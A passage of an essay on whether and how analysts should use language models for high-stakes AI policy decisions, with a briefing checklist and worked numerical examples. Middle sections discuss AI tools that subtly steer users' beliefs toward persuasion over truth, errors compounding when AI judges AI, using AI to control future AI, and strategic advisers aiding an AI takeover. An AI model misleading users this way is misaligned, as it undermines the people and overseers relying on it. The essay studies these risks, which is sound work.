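1. Write down the decision, the deadline and her own provisional answer before opening the model. For each option, note what it would make impossible later.

2. Sort the claims in the brief into facts, short-term forecasts, predictions about what a policy would cause, and judgements that nobody can check. Label them in the text, because a minister cannot see from the prose which is which.

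3. Have someone who did not write the brief open every reference and find the passage that supports the claim. If there is no time for this, cut the reference and the claim that depends on it.

4. Put a date on every statement about what AI can or cannot do, and search for newer results on the day the brief goes out. If the recommendation would change should AI progress twice as fast as expected, or half as fast, give both versions.

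5. For each company or government whose behavior matters, ask what it would gain by breaking its word and what event might change its mind. The search should include the wider political calendar, which is where Claude missed the climate summit. It is also worth asking the model to assume that its forecast failed and to explain why. FutureSearch's more accurate system emphasized this far more often than the ordinary models did, though the company had designed the structure of its explanations.

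6. When comparing policies, ask what would make each one more likely to pass, and whether the same thing would also affect the outcome. This catches the mistake in the licensing example.

7. Show the draft to someone who opposes the recommendation and has no connection with an AI company. Agreement from a second model is much weaker evidence, especially on how to regulate AI.

8. Calculate how confident the decision-maker would have to be for the recommendation to hold. If the loss from a mistake would be ten times the gain from being right, she needs to be more than 91% sure. An analyst who cannot name evidence for that much confidence should recommend an option that keeps the choice open, if one exists.

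9. Keep the brief short, with only the claims that the recommendation needs, and say which model helped and with what. For an irreversible decision, advise the minister to let at least a night pass between her last conversation with a model and her signature. A night will not undo persuasion, but it gives her time to ask a person who disagrees.

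## Deciding whether high stakes justify greater use

Some people who work on transformative AI think the high stakes of the coming decisions are a reason to use language models much more. Others think the stakes are a reason against this, because a mistake about a technology that could reshape society would do far more harm than a mistake in an ordinary paper.

### Why high stakes might call for greater use

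Decisions may arrive faster than people can study them. Suppose a policy institute needs six weeks to analyze a major decision about AI, so it can handle about eight a year. If AI speeds up technological change and such a decision arrives every ten days, the institute can analyze fewer than a quarter of them. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that AI tools could help people keep pace, because AI will think more cheaply and quickly than people and can spread knowledge beyond the specialist communities where much of it now stays. It describes possible software that traces any claim to its origin, shows how reliable a speaker has been, or briefs an official before an important decision. It also concedes that change may become too fast for even the best tools.

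Better tools might also prevent disasters that nobody wants, which a 2024 Forethought essay calls "unforced errors". Few powerful people want AI to escape human control, but the essay's author thinks many of them underestimate the risk. He would more than halve his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This personal judgement assumes that leaders who saw the danger would act on it, but competition might push some of them to continue anyway.

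In *Project ideas*, Finnveden considers one of the best arguments for postponing work on hard questions about AI to be that they can wait until AI is good enough to answer them. But he points out that AI may create the problems before it can help with them. For example, it might make a destructive technology cheap before it can give good advice on controlling it. He would therefore try to make AI able to give such advice sooner.

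Forethought also expects early advantages to compound. People with good reasoning tools can more easily recognize which other tools are good, while people with bad ones are less likely to notice what is wrong. Models trained on earlier models' output could also inherit accuracy instead of errors. In the past, improving or distorting a society's beliefs took constant human effort, and people had time to adapt. AI could reduce both the effort needed and the time to adapt. The Scientific Revolution is a suggestive historical parallel for improvement, as are cults that isolate their members for distortion, but nobody has measured how strongly such advantages compound. If they do compound, an early mistake in choosing tools would lead to further mistakes.

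Another argument for greater use is that people who abstain leave the tools to others. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts. One forecasting company has worked for the British government, and a cofounder of another worries that Russia or China may have better systems. Forethought's 2024 essay argues that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may all need powerful tools at about the same time to check one another.

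This is a better argument for having access to the tools and understanding them than for relying on them. A charity gains nothing by copying a hedge fund's methods on questions where those methods don't work. But a regulator with no experience of AI forecasts will struggle to judge one that a company submits as evidence that its product is safe.

### The plan to use AI on the problems it creates

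The most ambitious case for greater use concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast based on computing power, discussed it with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025. Under this plan, once AI can automate AI research, companies would redirect much of the AI's work from making AI more capable to making it safe. The AI would also work on defenses against biological and cyber attacks, on political institutions and on collective decision-making. Each generation of systems would help people control the next. According to Wiblin, every major AI company has some version of this plan.

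Cotra thinks the principle is sound. Cars helped criminals escape but also helped the police pursue them, and people use computers both to break into systems and to find their weaknesses. AI differs in that the useful period between automated AI research and uncontrollable AI might last a year or less. She is fairly optimistic about the approach but sees several ways it could fail. People would have to rely on AI they do not yet trust to find out whether AI can be trusted. When she spoke, no company had committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labor, and competition could make any company reluctant to do so.

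The plan gives analysts a reason to prepare, because new tools take time to put to use, but it does not imply that they should let today's models draw their conclusions for them. One safety researcher describes an optimistic scenario in which AI triples the pace of safety work for one year and raises it to ten times the original pace for the next. That would yield 13 years of work in two, a gain of 11 years. He expects difficulties, including delays in adopting the tools, to cut that gain by about half.

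Some of the preparation is thinking done without AI. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even an unfinished research agenda is useful, because people can later direct a capable AI to continue it. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

Demski's *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) warns of a related circularity. A team whose main approach to safety is to use AI to speed up safety work has not yet said what that work is. Demski would pair engineers who build AI tools with safety researchers who have their own approach and can tell whether the tools help. He found the models of the time useful for programming but useless for his mathematical and philosophical work. Models have improved greatly since then, but a team with no approach of its own would still face the same circularity.

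### Forecasts and strategic advice on demand

Other proposals concern tools that people can build now. Ozzie Gooen founded QURI, a small institute that made estimation software for researchers. He once wanted people to build structured numerical models that others could reuse, but progress in language models changed his mind. He came to favor AI systems that produce a forecast, or a model of a problem, on request. A user could change one assumption and rerun the analysis, for instance by telling the system to suppose that tomorrow's news reports a major crisis.

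The case for greater use is partly about price. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI system whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters might have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. The system gave a probability of 7%, a competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will know which was closest until 2040. The agreement between the two systems is also weak evidence that they are right, because Spiro found that leading models' forecasting errors are strongly correlated.

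Gooen suggests a method for questions with weak feedback, such as which strategy a government should follow on AI. An AI or a person proposes a strategy today. Everyone agrees that the most trusted AI available in ten years will score it, and forecasters predict that score now. A ministry with three proposals could compare their predicted scores without waiting ten years. The method replaces a question that has no checkable answer with one that will eventually have one. But the forecasters would be predicting the future AI's opinion, including its biases. If that AI had learned from today's models, it might approve of their mistakes.

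Gooen does not expect such systems to change decisions quickly. He thinks that even if transformative AI were five years away, AI advisers might take three of those years to become capable and trusted. He observes that decision-makers often ignore good forecasts, which weakens the claim that better tools would prevent unforced errors. QURI stopped new research in 2026, when Gooen left for Google DeepMind. He cited limited computing budgets and concern that little time was left before advanced AI.

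### Why high stakes might call for restraint

A rushed or slanted analysis does more harm when the stakes are higher. A slant is also hardest to detect in the largest decisions about AI, because feedback on them is weak.

People who want better tools share this concern. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes *epistemic misalignment*, in which a powerful tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth without their noticing. Forethought worries about this most in conceptual research, such as research on what would make an AI system conscious. People reading an explanation are poor judges of whether it clarifies a problem or merely satisfies them, so training a tool on their ratings could reward persuasion over truth. If the tool then misled people about consciousness, society might hand its future to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat machines that do feel.

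Using AI to judge AI may not solve this. Suppose 2% of a system's judgements are misleading, and developers use each generation to train the next. If each generation removes a fifth of the errors it inherits, about 0.2% of judgements are misleading after ten generations. If each generation instead increases the errors by a fifth, the figure is about 12%. Without a direct way to measure the errors, nobody can tell whether they are becoming more or less common.

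Forethought's other main worry is *trust lock-in*, in which people become attached to an early, mediocre tool that keeps recommending itself over better rivals. Forethought still favors early adoption in some areas, because some tool will benefit from being first anyway. This argument makes sense for people who can build or choose a better tool than the one that would otherwise win, but it is a poor reason to adopt whatever is already popular.

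The specialist who criticized Claude's paragraph on chip smuggling objects that policymakers do not need more text. He thinks Washington is already full of reports that hardly anyone reads but lacks accurate, thoughtful analysis. More text can make good analysis harder to find. Suppose an office receives 100 briefs, ten of them excellent, and has time to read ten at random. It reads one excellent brief on average. If models help people write another 100 ordinary briefs, the average falls to one half. The office could use a model to pick out the best briefs, but only if the model could recognize them.

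High stakes can also affect whether people accept a model's answer. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer Scott Alexander describes asking two AI systems about the chance of a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a goal to which his movement had recently committed its money and energy. The systems answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where such systems are reliable, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his views.

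He may well have been right about the range, but then an answer of 60% should not have encouraged him either. An analyst can avoid this problem if, before seeing a system's answers, she writes down which kinds of question she will trust it on.

### What higher stakes favor

An example with invented numbers shows how the stakes affect the choice of method. Suppose an analyst has to recommend one of two policies. If she works unaided, she is right 60% of the time and spends 2 units of effort. If she quickly delegates the question to a model, she is right 58% of the time and spends 1 unit. If she uses the model carefully, attempting an answer first and checking the output, she is right 66% of the time and spends 3 units. The value of each method is the stakes multiplied by its accuracy, minus the effort it takes.

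| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Value at stakes of 10 | Value at stakes of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | 60% | 2 | 4.0 | 598 |
| Quick delegation | 58% | 1 | 4.8 | 579 |
| Careful use | 66% | 3 | 3.6 | 657 |

Quick delegation is best at stakes of 10 because it takes little effort, and it remains best until stakes reach 25, when careful use becomes better. At stakes of 1,000, the effort required hardly matters.

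Higher stakes therefore favor the most accurate method, whether or not it involves a model. If careful use were right only 59% of the time, its value at stakes of 1,000 would be 587, and unaided work would be the best choice. Settling the dispute requires knowing whether careful use is more accurate than unaided work, but neither answer would justify careless use. The advantage of careful use over quick delegation grows with the stakes, so a question's importance is a reason to spend time on checking, not a reason to skip it.

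For short-term forecasts, careful use probably beats unaided work. In an experiment with 991 people, those with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant forecast 24% to 28% more accurately than those without it. AI systems have since become much better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question on the website Metaculus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Most policy analysts are not professional forecasters, so they have even more to gain from a good system. But they have to choose it well, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

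It is much less clear whether this success carries over to new kinds of question. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, and GPT-4.5 is an old model. But a proposal for an unprecedented AI treaty may have no active market for any model to use. For most strategic questions about transformative AI, there is no good evidence on whether careful use of models or unaided work is more accurate.

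The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose some mistakes are irreversible and add 2,000 to the loss. At stakes of 1,000, careful use is ahead of unaided work by 59. If careful use led to an irreversible mistake in three more cases out of every 100 than unaided work did, the extra loss would average 60 per case and cancel that advantage, even though careful use is right more often. How a method tends to fail therefore matters as well as how often. Any loss of skill from relying on a model would also make an analyst's unaided work and her checking less accurate in later years.

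### Working to a deadline

A deadline can change the comparison. Suppose a minister must decide by Friday, and unaided work would take until next month. Without a model, she would have to decide with no analysis, and might be right half the time. At stakes of 1,000, that is worth 500. Careful use is worth 657 if it can be finished by Friday. Quick delegation is worth 579, which is still 79 more than deciding with no analysis.

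But careful use takes more resources than unaided work in this example. If those resources are mostly the analyst's own time, careful use will miss the deadline too. It can meet the deadline only if the model does slow work quickly, such as reading 300 documents overnight, and the extra resources are money or other people's help with checking.

If careful use is too slow, the analyst should compare quick delegation with the best thing she could do in the same time without a model. If, for example, thinking for an hour and calling a specialist would make her right 59% of the time at a cost of 1, that is worth 589, slightly more than quick delegation. If it would make her right only 56% of the time, it is worth 559, and she should delegate. A hasty answer can also be worse than none if it is slanted enough that the minister is right only 48% of the time, since its value is then 479, less than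 the 500 she would get by relying on her own judgement.

Sometimes she can move the deadline. If a month's delay would reduce the value of the result by 50, waiting for careful use is worth 607, more than acting on the quick answer. Waiting for unaided work is worth only 548. So when someone argues that there is no time to check a model's work, it is reasonable to ask how much would be lost by a delay, and whether a temporary decision could serve until the work is checked.

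### Limiting models to parts of the work

Many researchers take a position between heavy use and abstention. The chip-smuggling specialist thinks it makes sense to use models to search, analyze data, brainstorm and criticize drafts, but not to write. Another opponent of model-written research is open to using them for search, summaries and grammar corrections, but rules out brainstorming as well as writing because of the risk that the model will take over the thinking.

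A researcher who uses a language model only for search and criticism can judge what it gives her before she reaches her own conclusion. She can read a paper it found, or decide that an objection it raised is mistaken. But a one-sided search can still mislead her, even if she writes every word herself.

Banning the use of models to reach conclusions may exclude some of their best uses, such as short-term forecasts. Deciding by track record would be better. A user can give a model's conclusion substantial weight if the model has done well on many similar questions, and otherwise use the model only for search and criticism.

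She can also reach her own conclusion independently and compare it with the model's. With the accuracies from the example and independent errors, she and the model would disagree on 48% of yes-or-no questions. If she always kept her own answer, she would still be right 60% of the time overall, so the comparison alone would not improve her accuracy. To reach 66%, she would have to investigate the disagreements and raise her accuracy on them from 52% to about 64%. Comparing answers helps her choose which questions to investigate, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that she and the model share.

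### Using, testing and building

The high stakes of decisions about AI may justify learning what models can do, even if they don't justify relying on them. Suppose the analyst in the example does not know whether careful use would make her right 66% or 56% of the time, and considers both equally likely. At stakes of 1,000, careful use is then worth 607 on average, slightly more than the 598 for unaided work. If she could test which accuracy was correct, she would use the model if it was 66% and work unaided if it was 56%, for an average of 627.5. The test would therefore be worth about 20 to her, ten times the cost of doing the work unaided. At stakes of 10, it would be worth nothing, because quick delegation would be best either way.

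This gives organizations that advise on major decisions a strong reason to test models, even if they distrust them. Forethought's 2024 essay suggests checking whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related matters with a model. If they do worse, the model may be misleading them even when each of its statements seems reasonable. The same experiment could compare careful use of a model with unaided work. Half of a group of analysts would answer questions about past decisions with a model, and half without. The outcomes of those decisions would be known, but unfamiliar to the analysts and the model.

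Long-range forecasts are harder to test. Researchers could train a model only on text from 2005 or earlier, have it forecast the following ten years, and score the forecasts immediately. Success would show that the model could anticipate a decade of ordinary change, but not that it could anticipate transformative AI.

People may be more willing to agree on a test before they know the model's answer. Forethought observes that people who believe they are right should expect a good method to support their view, but may oppose the method once they learn that its results contradict that view. Two groups that disagree about an AI treaty could therefore choose a forecasting system and a set of test questions together before asking the system about the treaty.

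Forethought expects that as AI takes over more of the work of building better tools, progress will depend less on programmers' time and more on computing power, users' trust and ways to measure whether a tool is accurate. Frontier AI companies have the computing power, but they may have reasons to shape the tools in their own interest. Forethought therefore suggests that organizations with less money and better incentives could evaluate tools publicly instead of building them. That would help buyers avoid popular but mediocre tools.

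Some preparation for building future systems takes years and is worth starting early. Forethought proposes collecting examples of decisions that experts consider wise, and recording researchers' internal discussions, so that these systems can learn from them. More AI labor may not speed this up much, because it depends on people making and discussing decisions at their usual pace.

Better strategic tools could also be dangerous. One critic of Gooen's proposals fears that strategic skill may be the last ability AI needs to take over, and would prefer more passive systems that check knowledge. Gooen replies that useful advisers need little power to act and that people can restrict them heavily. But even a heavily restricted adviser could help an AI company choose better research directions and develop dangerous capabilities sooner. Forethought suspects that speeding up progress in AI's ability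 to understand the world, relative to its ability to build new technology, would reduce risk, but is not confident.

Tools that trace a claim to its source seem the safest to build first. Forethought notes that provenance is hard to fake, and a user can open the original document to check the tool's answer. Tracing is also slow, and analysts in a hurry often skip it. A tool that recommended a national AI strategy might be far more valuable if it worked, but its users would have no comparable way to check its recommendation.
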